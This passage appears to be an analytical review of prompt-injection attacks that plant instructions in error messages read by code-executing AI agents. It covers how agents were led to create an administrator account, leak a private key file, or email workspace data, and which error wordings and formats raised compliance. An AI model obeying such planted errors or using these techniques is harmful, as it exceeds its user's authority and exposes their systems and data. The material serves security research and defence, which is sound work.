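# Exception-mediated injection and authorisation corruption in code-executing AI agents

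## How code-executing agents handle errors and permissions

A code-executing AI agent is a language model joined to software that runs the programs the model writes. A user types a request in ordinary English, and the model writes a short program or shell command. The software runs it and returns the output to the model, which then answers the user or writes another program. Many coding assistants work this way, as do agents that manage databases, spreadsheets and cloud accounts.

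Programs often fail, so developers pass the error message back to the model and let it try again. Anyone who can influence that message can therefore put text in front of the model just before it writes its next program. Exception-mediated injection means planting instructions in these error messages (an exception is an error that interrupts a running program). Authorisation corruption is a change to any record of what an agent may do that was not made or approved by someone entitled to change it. An injected error can cause such a change. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used the text of a database error to get an agent to create an administrator account.

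### A harmless task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the sales figures in a CSV file of several gigabytes. Felendler and colleagues use almost the same example to explain how the agent works.

The agent first looks for tools, which are functions that someone else has written and made available to agents, such as functions that read files or query a database. After finding one that reads files, the model writes a single Python script that opens the file, drops irrelevant rows, computes totals and averages, and formats the answer. The software runs this script in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. The gigabytes of data stay in the sandbox, and only the finished summary goes back to the model, which compares it with the user's request.

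Suppose one cell in the column of amounts contains the word "twelve" and the rest contain numerals. Python stops at that cell and raises an error with the message that it could not convert the string "twelve" to a number. The software sends this message to the model. The model writes a second script that differs only in skipping cells it can't read as numbers, and this script runs to the end. This cycle of failure, rewriting and rerunning is the regeneration loop. In the design that Felendler and colleagues describe, it continues until a program succeeds or the agent reaches a preset retry limit.

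An agent can run one script, and then a second, without anyone reviewing either. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, a security consultant's account of a popular framework for such agents called smolagents, recalls first thinking that the idea "sounds risky". The framework's default sandbox reduces the risk by blocking access to the operating system and letting model-written code import only eleven Python modules, for things like arithmetic, dates and text. Pandas, the library most programmers would use to read a CSV file, is not among the eleven. Developers can add it, and a course with over 100,000 sign-ups showed them how. Williams found that once a developer has allowed pandas, numpy or json, a hostile prompt can get the agent to read and overwrite files on the disk, though the attack did not work every time. So even a task as simple as summarising sales involves a decision about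 permissions, which a developer could easily make without noticing.

### From single calls to whole programs

Agents commonly find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. A server program offers the tools, and a client program around the model lists them and makes the calls. MCP's main software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month when the current version of the standard came out on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

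In the original way of using MCP, the model makes one call at a time. It writes a request, the client sends it to the server, and the result enters the model's context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) before the model makes the next call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) gives the example of an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from one service and attaches it to a customer record in another. The model processes the whole transcript twice, first reading it and then copying it out, which can add 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a two-hour meeting. Tool descriptions also take up space, and an agent with thousands of tools may have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens before it reaches the user's request.

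The alternative, Code Execution MCP (CE-MCP), is the design used in the CSV example. The tools appear to the model as functions, and the model writes a program that calls them. In Anthropic's own worked example, which is a favourable one, this cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports that, on web research benchmarks, calling search tools from code used 24% fewer input tokens and raised performance by 11% on average. These more modest gains are probably a better guide to what a developer would see on that kind of work.

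Another reason for the move, besides cost, is that models may be better at writing code than at calling tools. Varda and Pai argue this in *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post for the hosting company Cloudflare. They attribute the difference to training data, which contains code from millions of real projects but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. InfoQ (2026) later reported that Cloudflare's server gives the agent just two tools, one to search for operations and one to execute code, instead of a separate tool for each operation.

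Felendler and colleagues compared the two designs on tasks drawn from ten MCP servers, using three OpenAI models. CE-MCP used less time, fewer tokens and fewer turns in every configuration, and mostly did the tasks about as well. It did worse on some tasks that spanned three servers, typically because the model had left a conditional branch out of its program. An agent that makes one call at a time sees each result before choosing the next step and can sometimes recover from such a mistake.

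The designs also differ in how much external text the model reads. With single calls, it reads everything that every tool returns. With CE-MCP, intermediate results stay in the sandbox unless the program prints or returns them, which should make it harder to attack the model with instructions hidden in a document. A crash partly undoes this protection. When the sales script failed, the word "twelve" passed from a cell in a huge file into the model's context, because Python quotes the offending value in its error message. Anyone able to edit the table could therefore write part of that message.

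### How a failure reaches the model

The current MCP specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), provides two ways of reporting a failure. A protocol error means that something was wrong with the request itself, such as the name of a tool that does not exist. Clients MAY show these to the model. A tool execution error means that the tool received a proper request and could not carry it out: a service was down, a value was out of range, a business rule forbade the operation. The server returns an error of this sort as an ordinary result with a field named isError set to true, and here the wording is stronger. Clients SHOULD give tool execution errors to the model "to enable self-correction". (In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer needs a good reason to depart from.)

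Earlier Model Context Protocol guidance was ambiguous about requests with invalid values, and some servers reported them as protocol errors, which the client caught and the model never saw. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal the project has since accepted, describes how this affected the code editor Cursor. When a user gave only a day and a month, Cursor would typically send a date in 2024, then repeat the same failing request three times because the model was not told what was wrong. The proposal lets the model read the error message. This sensible fix also widened the error path, meaning the set of routes by which failure reports reach the model.

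The specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return (MUST), but only recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model (SHOULD). In some important attacks the server is the attacker, so the requirement on servers may not protect the client. The client check that the specification spells out compares structured results with a schema, a formal description of their expected shape. Error messages are usually free text, so this check usually doesn't cover them.

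In CE-MCP, a tool's error goes through more steps before it reaches the model. Typically the called function raises an exception, the program crashes if it doesn't handle the exception, and the sandbox collects whatever the crash printed. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* shows what the model usually receives next: an empty field for normal output, an error field reporting an undefined variable, and a return code of 1, where 0 would have meant success. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* describes a similar process. The framework logs the result of each step to the agent's memory and writes the logs out as messages to the model before the next step. Felendler and colleagues observe that agents commonly receive exceptions verbatim and plan their next program from them, which they call an implicit control channel. The term seems right, since the developers thought of the channel as a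 debugging aid.

### Why a model can't reliably tell data from instructions

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which a third party plants instructions in material that an agent will read while doing its user's task. The instructions can be in a web page, an email, a comment in a source file, a cell in a spreadsheet or anything else the agent reads.

Ordinary software can defend against injection. A well-written database program, for example, sends the command and the user's data separately, and the database will not run the data even if it looks like a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and tool results as one sequence of tokens. Varda and Pai explain that a model reads a tool's result exactly as it would read input from the user, except that the client puts special markers around the result which a user can't type. The model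 learns in training what those markers mean and tends to respect them, but nothing enforces this.

Even a model that recognised the markers perfectly would still have to work out how far to act on the marked text, because the markers only indicate where it came from. The model can't ignore whatever tools return, because its job is to act on it. An error saying that a departure date must be in the future is in effect an instruction to send a different date, and under the MCP specification, the model should follow it. An error recommending a change of permissions is phrased the same way and arrives through the same channel. To tell them apart, the model has to judge what the user would have wanted, and models sometimes get such judgements wrong.

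A public competition run in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured a similar rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 41 scenarios the organisers wrote, 15 for coding agents, 18 for agents that call tools and 8 for agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had a harmless user task, a harmful action for the attacker to bring about, and one place where the attacker could insert text. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent perform the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. An automatic check of the agent's actions tested the first condition, and a language model judged the second.

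In the competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was 2.51% for coding agents, 4.82% for tool-calling agents and 3.13% for agents that operated a screen. Dziemian and colleagues tentatively suggest that the coding scenarios had the lowest rate because the organisers built them from real transcripts, which may resemble the material used in safety training.

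These percentages count every attempt, including the many that participants tried once and abandoned, so they don't measure how likely a persistent attacker is to fail. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The attack success rates are also lower because the model had to conceal the harmful action for an attack to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, about twice its official rate, and the 16% is the more relevant figure for an automated system where nobody reads the final reply. However, the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers seldom have that much help. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models date mostly from 2025,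 and newer ones may do better. The researchers later tested Gemini 3 Pro on a set of attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 16% of them succeeded, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The organisers typically planted text for coding agents in comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed code changes. The 2.51% therefore covers planted text in general, and the rate for the planted errors used in exception-mediated injection could be higher or lower.

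The competition supports the claim that the weakness is general. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also beat every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. One of the more effective strategies against both the Claude and GPT families was to fake the syntax and delimiters that separate parts of a conversation, as one would expect if models learn those boundaries only approximately. Training clearly helps, since attack success rates differ between models by a factor of seventeen, but it has not produced a model that never confuses one part of a conversation with another.

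### Where permission is recorded

Whether a successful injection does damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The record of these permissions, called the authorisation state, can be stored in three places.

One thing that can be corrupted is the model's belief about who the user is and what the user has allowed. The model bases this belief on statements in its context and plans accordingly. The belief becomes corrupt when, for example, a tool returns a record in which someone has changed the user's role from "viewer" to "administrator", and the model then plans as though it had an administrator's powers. Felendler and colleagues list this among the threats to CE-MCP.

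Permissions are also stored in the systems that the agent works on, such as the table of accounts in a database, the access list of a shared folder, or the roles in a cloud service. A planted error might lead the agent to corrupt the access list by adding a line that lets a stranger read the sales file.

The last place is the record kept by an enforcing component. This component could be a client that asks the user to approve sensitive actions and remembers the answers, or an authoriser, which sits outside the model and permits or refuses each proposed action. The record is corrupt if, for example, the user approved reading one file and a fault or an intruder changes the entry to approval for the whole folder.

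An agent's false belief about permissions may have no effect if the server checks for itself what the caller may do. The MCP specification recommends such a check for the identifiers that tools issue to keep track of a shopping basket or an open database session. A server that authenticates its callers should verify their authorisation on every call, rather than treat possession of the identifier as proof of it. A false entry in a stored access list is worse, because it outlasts the conversation and grants access to people who have never used the agent. If the component that enforces permissions has a false record of its own, the check still runs but allows the forbidden action.

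Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate powers that someone tricks into using them on that person's behalf. Norm Hardy, a programmer, coined the name in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept its usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user who was allowed to run the compiler but not to touch those records asked it to save some output and supplied the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

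An agent is a deputy of this kind, with the added weakness that it takes plain-language instructions from input that strangers can write to. Suppose the agent summarising the sales file can also edit the customer database with the user's permissions. If the text of an error leads it to edit the database, the database receives a request from an authorised caller. Keeping passwords away from the model helps prevent theft but does not solve this problem. Varda and Pai point out that in Cloudflare's design, model-written code can't leak an access key because it never has one. The code calls a function, and a supervising program adds the key to the outgoing request. But the program adds the key whether an attacker or the user prompted the call.

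## A database error that leads an agent to create an administrator

In February 2026, Felendler and colleagues published an experiment in which an agent misused its powers in this way. The agent answered questions about a database of people, passkeys and doors, which it reached through an MCP server. The server's tools let it read the schema (the names of the tables and their columns), run queries, open and refresh a session, add users, and grant people access to doors. The agent was an extension of Anthropic's published CE-MCP design.

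Felendler and colleagues call the attack exception-mediated code injection, although the attacker doesn't have to write any code. The exception can be ordinary English, which the model turns into a program.

In each attack, Felendler and colleagues changed one component of the server and left the agent, the user's task and the other tools alone. The attacker can therefore choose what a particular tool returns, or how the server describes it, but can't alter the developer's instructions or the user's question. They also assume that the user is honest. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran queries it shouldn't have, got stuck in an endless regeneration loop, changed something without authorisation, or gave a wrong answer while reporting success.

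### Sixteen classes of threat

Felendler and colleagues first listed the threats to CE-MCP to decide what to test. They used MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers, from the language model to the tools and other agents around it. They found sixteen classes of threat and sorted them by the phase of the agent's work in which each threat's effect appears.

| Phase | Classes of threat |
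|---|---|
| Finding tools | Instructions planted in file and directory names (P1.1); misleading tool names (P1.2) |
| Planning and writing code | Hostile text in prompts, retrieved data or tool descriptions (P2.1); planning manipulation by exceptions (P2.2) |
| Running code | Tool output that ends up running as code (P3.1); tool output that reshapes a shell command or query (P3.2); disguised or delayed payloads (P3.3) |
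| Returning results | Poisoned decision values (P4.1); malformed response structures (P4.2); authorisation state corruption (P4.3) |
| Runtime impact | Evaluating an attacker's input as code (P5.1); use of dangerous system modules (P5.2); data theft (P5.3); access to files outside the permitted area (P5.4); exhaustion of resources (P5.5); attempts to escape isolation (P5.6) |

The six classes of runtime impact are kinds of damage an attacker can do after getting harmful code to run. Only the other ten classes are ways of attacking the agent.

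In planning manipulation by exceptions (P2.2), a malicious or compromised tool raises an exception whose text contains a false diagnosis of the failure or instructions for the agent. This text can change the agent's next program without containing executable code, so a filter that searched tool output for hostile code would miss it.

Poisoned decision values (P4.1) are false data that the agent trusts and uses to filter, rank or choose between actions. For example, a program might cancel any passkey with more than five failed attempts at a door. If a hostile tool reported no failed attempts for a stolen passkey, the program would apply its rule correctly and still leave the passkey active.

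With malformed response structures (P4.2), the attacker changes the shape of the data. For example, each passkey's record might have a field that records whether someone has cancelled it. If the tool leaves this field out and the program treats a missing value as "not cancelled", the program will list people whose passkeys no longer work, even if every value it received is true.

Felendler and colleagues define authorisation state corruption (P4.3) as the manipulation of roles, permissions, access scopes or tokens in a tool's response, which gives the agent a false belief about its privileges. This definition does not cover changes to the permissions stored in a database.

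### From a question about door C to a new administrator

A user asks which people have access to door C. The model needs the table names to query the database, so it writes a program that reads the schema. The attacker controls the schema tool, which supplies a valid schema and then raises an exception containing the attacker's instructions. The program stops, and the software passes the exception to the model as it would any other error.

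The model then writes a new program that follows the instructions. The program uses the tool for adding users to create an administrator account, uses the tool for granting access to give that account access to every door, and then runs the query the user asked for. The valid schema probably helps the attacker, because without it the query might fail again and draw attention to the problem.

To the user, this can look like a task that ran into a minor problem and then succeeded. The only clue may be in the list of people who can open door C, where the new administrator could appear because the program grants access before it runs the query. A user who knew everyone on the list might notice the unfamiliar name.

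The program can carry out the attack from inside its sandbox, because the sandbox has to let tool calls through for the agent to be useful. The developer had given this agent the tools for adding users and granting access, so the server received valid requests from an authorised caller and carried them out. Checking the program for forbidden modules or dangerous commands would probably not have stopped the attack, because the program contained only calls to tools the agent was allowed to use.

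Felendler and colleagues conclude that isolation alone can't stop attacks that stay within the sandbox's permitted capabilities, and they propose, among other defences, a separate model that screens exceptions. The developer could also have removed the tools that the attack relied on, since an agent that only answers questions about doors doesn't need to create administrators.

The attack is useful only to someone who can write a tool's error messages but can't change the accounts, since anyone who controlled the whole database server could add the administrator directly. Felendler and colleagues created this situation by altering one tool on a server and leaving the powerful tools beside it intact. That is convenient for an experiment but probably uncommon in practice. The hostile text is more likely to come from a different server, or from an outside service that a trustworthy tool contacts.

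*Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), a set of demonstrations for the security company CyberArk, shows how the outside service could do it. Kosman's agent had a tool that asked an online weather service for a forecast and returned whatever the service sent back. Neither the tool's code nor its description contained anything malicious. The service replied with an error message that listed the contents of a private key file as a required part of the request. The model used a different server to read the file, put the contents in a new request and received the forecast. The attacker needed to control only the weather service, which had no access to the user's files.

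### Three other attacks on the door database

The remaining attacks in the study by Felendler and colleagues don't use planted exceptions. In one (P1.1), the server includes a schema file with a description telling the agent to reverse the condition in the user's query. When the user asks who has access to door C, the agent instead requests records about every door except C, then reports that the task is complete. Security software would have little reason to block the query, which is valid and only reads data.

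Another attack (P2.1) traps the agent in a regeneration loop. The description of the database connection tool requires the agent to refresh the session immediately after connecting. But refreshing the session invalidates the connection, so any program that follows the description fails, and the model keeps writing new programs with the same mistake. Felendler and colleagues describe the loop as infinite, though their general account of CE-MCP includes a retry limit. In an agent with such a limit, the attack would use up the allowed attempts and leave the user without an answer.

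The last attack (P3.2) uses a tool that is supposed to look up a person's passkey. The user asks which doors Emma can open, and the tool returns John's passkey. The program uses this passkey in a query and reports John's doors as Emma's, though its code contains no visible mistake.

Felendler and colleagues classify the passkey attack as execution sink manipulation, in which a tool's output reshapes a command or query. But it seems closer to what they call poisoned decision values, because John's passkey is a false value in an otherwise correct query and doesn't change the query's structure.

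For this attack, the paper's summary table also has a tick for CE-MCP and a dash for ordinary MCP. But an ordinary agent seems vulnerable too. If it received John's passkey when it asked for Emma's, it would put the wrong passkey into its next call and get the same wrong answer. A conventional program with no language model would do the same. This is a reason to be cautious about the table's other comparisons between the two designs.

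### What the experiment tested

Felendler and colleagues ran the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and April 2025. They write that success rates were consistent across the two models, but they give no figures, and their summary table contains only ticks and dashes. A tick could mean that an attack worked every time or only in some trials. Their description of the code repository lists the agent, the malicious servers, scripts for launching the attacks and instructions for repeating them, but no log of results, so readers who want a success rate would apparently have to run the attacks themselves.

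Felendler and colleagues infer from the consistency between models that the failures come mainly from the architecture. Two models from the same company are weak evidence for this, because they may share weaknesses from similar training. Success rates also differed widely between models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The architectural explanation is more convincing for the passkey attack than for the administrator attack. Even a perfectly suspicious model might have no way to tell that the passkey was John's, but the model in the administrator attack could have noticed that creating an account had nothing to do with the user's question.

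Felendler and colleagues also tested fewer threats than one of their tables implies. The table marks parts of the threat model as tested or only analysed, and the rows marked as tested contain thirteen of the sixteen classes, but the evaluation describes only four attacks. One of those rows covers disguised payloads, running an attacker's input as code, and using dangerous system modules, and none of the four attacks appears to involve any of these. It is safer to treat most of the list as a reasoned account of what could go wrong.

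The administrator attack doesn't fit its label either. Felendler and colleagues present it as their example of authorisation state corruption (P4.3), which they define as falsified authorisation data in a tool's response. The agent had permission to create administrators and used it. Nobody falsified a role or a token, and the agent didn't have to be wrong about its own powers. The attacker used a planted exception, the method described under P2.2, to corrupt the permissions stored in the database. The outcome has no obvious place among the six classes of runtime impact, since none covers the harmful use of a tool that the agent is allowed to call.

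A server that checks each caller's permissions itself can make a falsified role harmless, but that check would not have stopped the door attack, because the agent's account had the necessary permission. Felendler and colleagues did not test the threat they defined as P4.3, so they did not show whether an agent that reads a false role in a tool's response will go on to do something harmful.

### Whether ordinary agents are immune

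Felendler and colleagues describe the administrator attack as exclusive to CE-MCP because traditional MCP "treats exceptions as non-executable feedback" and doesn't allow state changes through regeneration. This is true in the narrow sense that an agent making one tool call at a time doesn't rewrite a program after an error, so an attacker can't influence the rewrite.

In both CE-MCP and ordinary agents, the model reads the exception as text and decides what to do about it; the exception itself isn't executable. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists an ordinary agent's options after a failed call: the model can repeat the call, change its arguments, call something else or answer the user. If the agent has a tool for creating administrators, it could carry out the same attack in separate calls, adding the user, granting the access and then running the query.

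Other researchers had already shown ordinary agents acting on false errors. Kosman published his weather demonstration, which used direct tool calls, in May 2025, about nine months before the door experiment. He also built a calculator that required a private key file to add two numbers. The model supplied the file and got the correct sum. Kosman gives no success rates, and his attacks stole information without changing anyone's permissions, so they show only that an error can lead an ordinary agent to use an unrelated tool.

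*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests ordinary MCP agents, includes a closer parallel. In its False Error attack, a malicious tool returns a made-up error with instructions that the agent must supposedly follow to get its result. The example instructs the agent to shut down a running process on the computer, which changes the system's state, as creating an account does. The test uses real tools rather than simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues credit the attack to earlier work, so the general idea was already known when Felendler and colleagues named their version.

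*VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) used planted errors to get four models with ordinary tool calling to email data to an attacker, but the coding agents Gemini CLI and Codex, which can run commands, refused. The ability to execute code evidently doesn't alone determine whether an agent obeys a planted error.

None of these researchers repeated the door experiment on an ordinary agent, and Felendler and colleagues support their claim of exclusivity with an argument about architecture. A test could settle the question by connecting both kinds of agent to the same door database, with the same models and planted exception, and counting how often each creates the administrator. Given the other evidence, it would be surprising if the ordinary agent never created one.

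### Several changes in one program

CE-MCP may still make the attack more dangerous, because one program can make several state changes. Once the door program starts, it can create the account, grant the access and run the query without returning to the model. With an ordinary agent, the model can change its plan after each call, and the software can prompt the user for approval before continuing.

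Approval prompts can also become less informative. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes the usual arrangement, in which the model sees a single tool that accepts a program. If the software around the model asks for approval only when the model uses a tool, the user will get one request to run some code. With an ordinary agent, the same policy would produce a separate request to create an administrator, which is much easier to recognise as a mistake. To catch the mistake in a program, the user would have to read the code and notice the extra lines.

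The pauses between an ordinary agent's tool calls provide human review only if someone checks the calls, and many developers let their agents make them without asking anyone. The model still sees each result, but a model that has just obeyed a planted instruction to create an account may well obey the next one too. Felendler and colleagues do not measure how much difference the pauses make.

Developers can also make CE-MCP programs pause for a user's approval. Cloudflare's *Codemode*, which appears to be an earlier version of the documentation, says that programs could not stop for approval, so the system left out any tool that required it. *How Code Mode works* describes a design that allows these tools. The software that supervises the sandbox intercepts every tool call before it takes effect, and developers can choose which tools require approval. When a program calls one of them, the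 supervising software stops the program and records the proposed action. The application can then show the user the tool and its arguments.

If the user approves, Cloudflare's system reruns the program from the beginning. It normally gives the program the recorded results of calls that have already succeeded instead of repeating those calls. When the program reaches the approved action, the system performs it and lets the program continue until it finishes or needs another approval. The model doesn't have to write code for pausing and resuming.

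In the door example, a user who had asked a question about access would see a request to create an administrator and would probably refuse. The planted exception would still reach the model, since the system returns failures to the agent, and the model might still write the harmful program. But the program would stop before it created the account.

The protection depends on the developer requiring approval for the right tools. Suppose the developer required it for granting access to doors but not for adding users. The program would create the administrator and then pause for approval before granting door access. If the user refused, the program would end, but the administrator would remain, because rejecting an action in Cloudflare's system does not undo earlier ones. The developer could trigger a separate rollback, but this would remove the account only if whoever connected the tool for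 adding users had also written a way to reverse its action.

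## Whether agents obey error messages more than ordinary results

In the door experiment, the model created an administrator after reading an exception. Felendler and colleagues didn't test whether it would have done the same if the instructions had been in a successful query result. In June 2026, Patel and Pai published a comparison in which they planted instructions in both error messages and successful results, and counted how often four models obeyed. The models obeyed the first error message three times as often as the successful results. But there were very few runs, and the two kinds of message also differed in wording, so it's still unclear whether errors are more persuasive.

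The answer affects where developers should put their defences. If models obey instructions in error messages more than those in ordinary results, the error path needs extra protection. If they obey planted text about equally wherever they find it, screening only errors leaves attackers free to plant instructions in successful results.

### The implicit authority hypothesis

Patel and Pai hypothesise that error messages have "implicit authority". They suggest that an error puts the model into a corrective mode of reasoning, in which it looks for a fix and skips its usual safety checks. For example, a model that distrusts a search result asking it to email a file to a stranger might send the email if an error message presented it as part of fixing a failed search.

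This is plausible, since developers pass errors to models for them to act on, and nearly all of those errors are presumably honest.

The hypothesis is that a model is more likely to follow an instruction in an error than the same instruction in a successful result, because errors put it into a distinct corrective mode. Patel and Pai themselves call the idea of such a mode speculative. Models could behave this way without one, because an error usually holds up the user's task and following the instruction may look like the only way to finish.

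### How Patel and Pai tested it

As in the door experiment, the attacker controls only one tool. The agent makes ordinary tool calls and has five tools, including one that searches a codebase and one that sends email. Its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is neutral, so the results reflect the model's own caution rather than a warning from the developer.

In Patel and Pai's examples, the user wants to find something in the code, and the planted text tells the agent to email information about the project to an outside address. In the error messages, the information requested is a list of the files in the workspace. A list of file names is less sensitive than the private key in Kosman's demonstrations, and sending it changes nobody's permissions. Models might refuse more often when told to create an administrator, so the compliance rates may not carry over to authorisation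 corruption.

Each model received three successful results with planted instructions and one original error message. Patel and Pai then varied the error in seven ways.

| Kind of variation | What changes |
|---|---|
| Error type | The failure that the message reports, such as an expired login or too many requests |
| Framing | Whether the planted text reads as an order, a repair step, a policy or a report of something already done |
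| Authority markers | The number of official-looking details around the instruction |
| Position | Where the instruction stands in relation to the explanation of the failure |
| Specificity | Whether names in the message are generic or resemble those of real developer services |
| Urgency | How much time pressure or threat the message contains |
| Rephrasing | The wording, which another language model rewrites |

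They measured whether the model carried out the planted action (compliance), whether it failed to detect the attack (evasion of detection), and whether the attack diverted the agent from the user's task (derailment). An attack can succeed on one measure and fail on another. The agent in the door experiment obeyed the attacker and still answered the user's question, while another agent might refuse the planted instruction but also abandon the task.

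### What the numbers can support

The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Z AI's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Patel and Pai report compliance as percentages, but each percentage represents only a few runs.

| Planted text | Compliance | Apparent number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful results | 16.7% on average | 2 of 12 |
| First error message | 50% on average | 2 of 4 |
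| All error variants | 23% to 67%, depending on the model | 72 of 158 across the four models |
| Best error variant | 100% on every model | Probably 1 of 1 for each model |

The claim that errors triple the success rate comes from the first two rows. Each case appears to have been a single run, which would make sixteen runs in total. The model obeyed in four of them, including two of the four error runs. A one-sided Fisher exact test gives the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the type of message made no difference, every set of four runs would be equally likely to be the four in which the model obeyed. Of the 1,820 possible sets, 445 include at least two error runs, so the probability is about 0.24. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established.

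If the true rates were 17% and 50%, a larger experiment with roughly 30 to 40 independent runs of each kind would usually detect the difference.

Qwen3-Coder went against the hypothesis, complying less with the first error than with the successful results. Since there was only one error run, it must have ignored the error and obeyed at least one of the three successful results. One run is too few to show that Qwen3-Coder is an exception or that any other model fits the hypothesis.

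The 100% for the best variant is weak evidence that it works reliably. The shares for the four models appear to be 26 of 39, 26 of 40, 11 of 40 and 9 of 39, which suggests that Patel and Pai ran each variant once per model. A variant tried once can only score 0% or 100%, so the best variant scores 100% if any of the forty or so works, and it might fail on a second attempt.

A similar search of reworded successful results would probably have found one that scored "100%" too. If each rewording had a one in six chance of working, in line with the 16.7% average, the chance that at least one of forty independent rewordings would work would be 1 − (5/6)^40, or more than 99.9%. But Patel and Pai searched for better wordings only for the errors.

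The full set of variants gives better evidence for the hypothesis. Models obeyed in 72 of 158 runs, or 46%, well above 16.7%. The weak point is now the 16.7% figure, which comes from two compliances in twelve runs and is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 48%. The variants were also all versions of the same message, so the 158 runs provide less information than runs with 158 unrelated messages would.

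Patel and Pai also report that placing the instruction in the middle of the error's explanation was the most effective change on all four models. This may work by making the instruction look like part of the recovery procedure. But each model had only forty runs across seven kinds of variation, an average of fewer than six per kind, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

### Differences in wording

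A fair test of the hypothesis would keep the instruction the same and change only whether it arrives in an error or a successful result. Patel and Pai describe their instructions as the same in both conditions, but their examples differ. The successful result contains the search results the user wanted, followed by a request, marked as important, to send them to someone else. The error omits the results and includes an instruction to send a list of files before trying again.

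A model that reads the successful result can ignore the note and still answer the user, whereas a model that reads the error has no answer yet and has apparently just been told how to get one. Labelling the note as important may also have made models less likely to follow it, since attackers often use such labels and recent models may have learned to discount them. Either difference could explain why the error worked better, even if models give errors no special authority.

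Researchers could separate these explanations by placing the same instruction in two error messages and two successful results. In each pair, one message would make following the instruction a condition of finishing the task, and the other would make it optional. For example, a successful search could return the first page of matches with a notice that the agent must follow the instruction to get the rest. If errors have an authority of their own, models should obey them more often than successful results, whether the instruction is compulsory or optional. If models are only trying to finish the task, they should obey the two compulsory messages about equally often.

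### What the models' reasoning shows

Patel and Pai made a more controlled comparison in an appendix. They selected five planted texts that had worked on at least one model and presented each to GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both as a structured error with labelled fields and as plain text. They kept the user's task, the earlier conversation and the position of the planted text the same. They tested each text three times in each format, which gave fifteen pairs per model, and then read the reasoning that the models produced before acting.

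GLM-5.1's reasoning treated the instruction as a necessary step in the procedure in eight of fifteen runs (53%) with the structured error, and in none with plain text. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognised the structured error as a possible attempt to steal data and refused. When it obeyed, its reasoning didn't mention safety. Patel and Pai infer that the format influences how the model first classifies the text, and that a model which takes it for a routine requirement never weighs the danger.

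A difference of eight in fifteen versus none in fifteen would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, so this is probably the best evidence in the study. But the selection of texts favoured structured errors. All five had already worked in that format, and no comparable search had produced texts that worked well in plain form.

The plain-text message was also an error, and in one run GLM-5.1's reasoning referred to it as one before rejecting the instruction as suspicious. The appendix therefore compares two ways of formatting an error and doesn't test whether the same instruction would have worked in a successful result.

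Gemini's reasoning is weak evidence about why it obeyed. A model that overlooks a danger won't mention it, whether the instruction comes from an error, an email or a web page. In the one plain-text run where Gemini obeyed, its reasoning followed the same pattern.

*ToolHazard* (2026) found that format had the opposite effect. Planted instructions succeeded substantially more often in free-form tool output than in structured formats such as JSON. The paper suggests this is because explicit syntax separates data from instructions, while free text has no clear boundaries. Both findings could be right, since *ToolHazard* concerns tool output in general and the appendix concerns errors. Labelled fields might make ordinary data easier to recognise as data but also make a false error look more official.

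This disagreement matters for code-executing agents because their errors often combine the two formats. In Anthropic's sandbox, for example, an exception's free text arrives inside a labelled error field. Neither study tested this combination, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

### False errors and fake users

Before Patel and Pai called the error-handling loop an unexamined attack surface, Zhang and colleagues had measured it with their False Error attack. Their much larger benchmark tested ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, with instructions planted in several places. False errors achieved the attacker's goal in 39.21% of cases on average, compared with 20% for instructions in a file that the agent retrieved and 45.69% for tool results that impersonated the user.

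False errors succeeded more often than instructions planted in retrieved files on nine of the ten models, which fits the implicit authority hypothesis. But the file attack was harder to carry out, because the agent first had to find and open the file. This attack never succeeded on five models, some of which may never have reached the planted text. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the file also contains the information the user wanted, so again the agent could ignore the instruction and still finish the task.

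The comparison with impersonated users counts against the idea that errors are especially persuasive. Both attacks put text directly in a malicious tool's response, so the agent doesn't have to search for it in either case. The fake user message worked better on six models and the false error on four. A message that appears to come from the user has an obvious claim to authority, so it's not surprising that it often worked better.

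How readily agents obey false errors evidently depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed them in 85.25% of cases and GPT-5 in only 1.31%. GPT-5 obeyed retrieved files in 30% of cases and was the only model to obey them more often than false errors.

### Authority from tone

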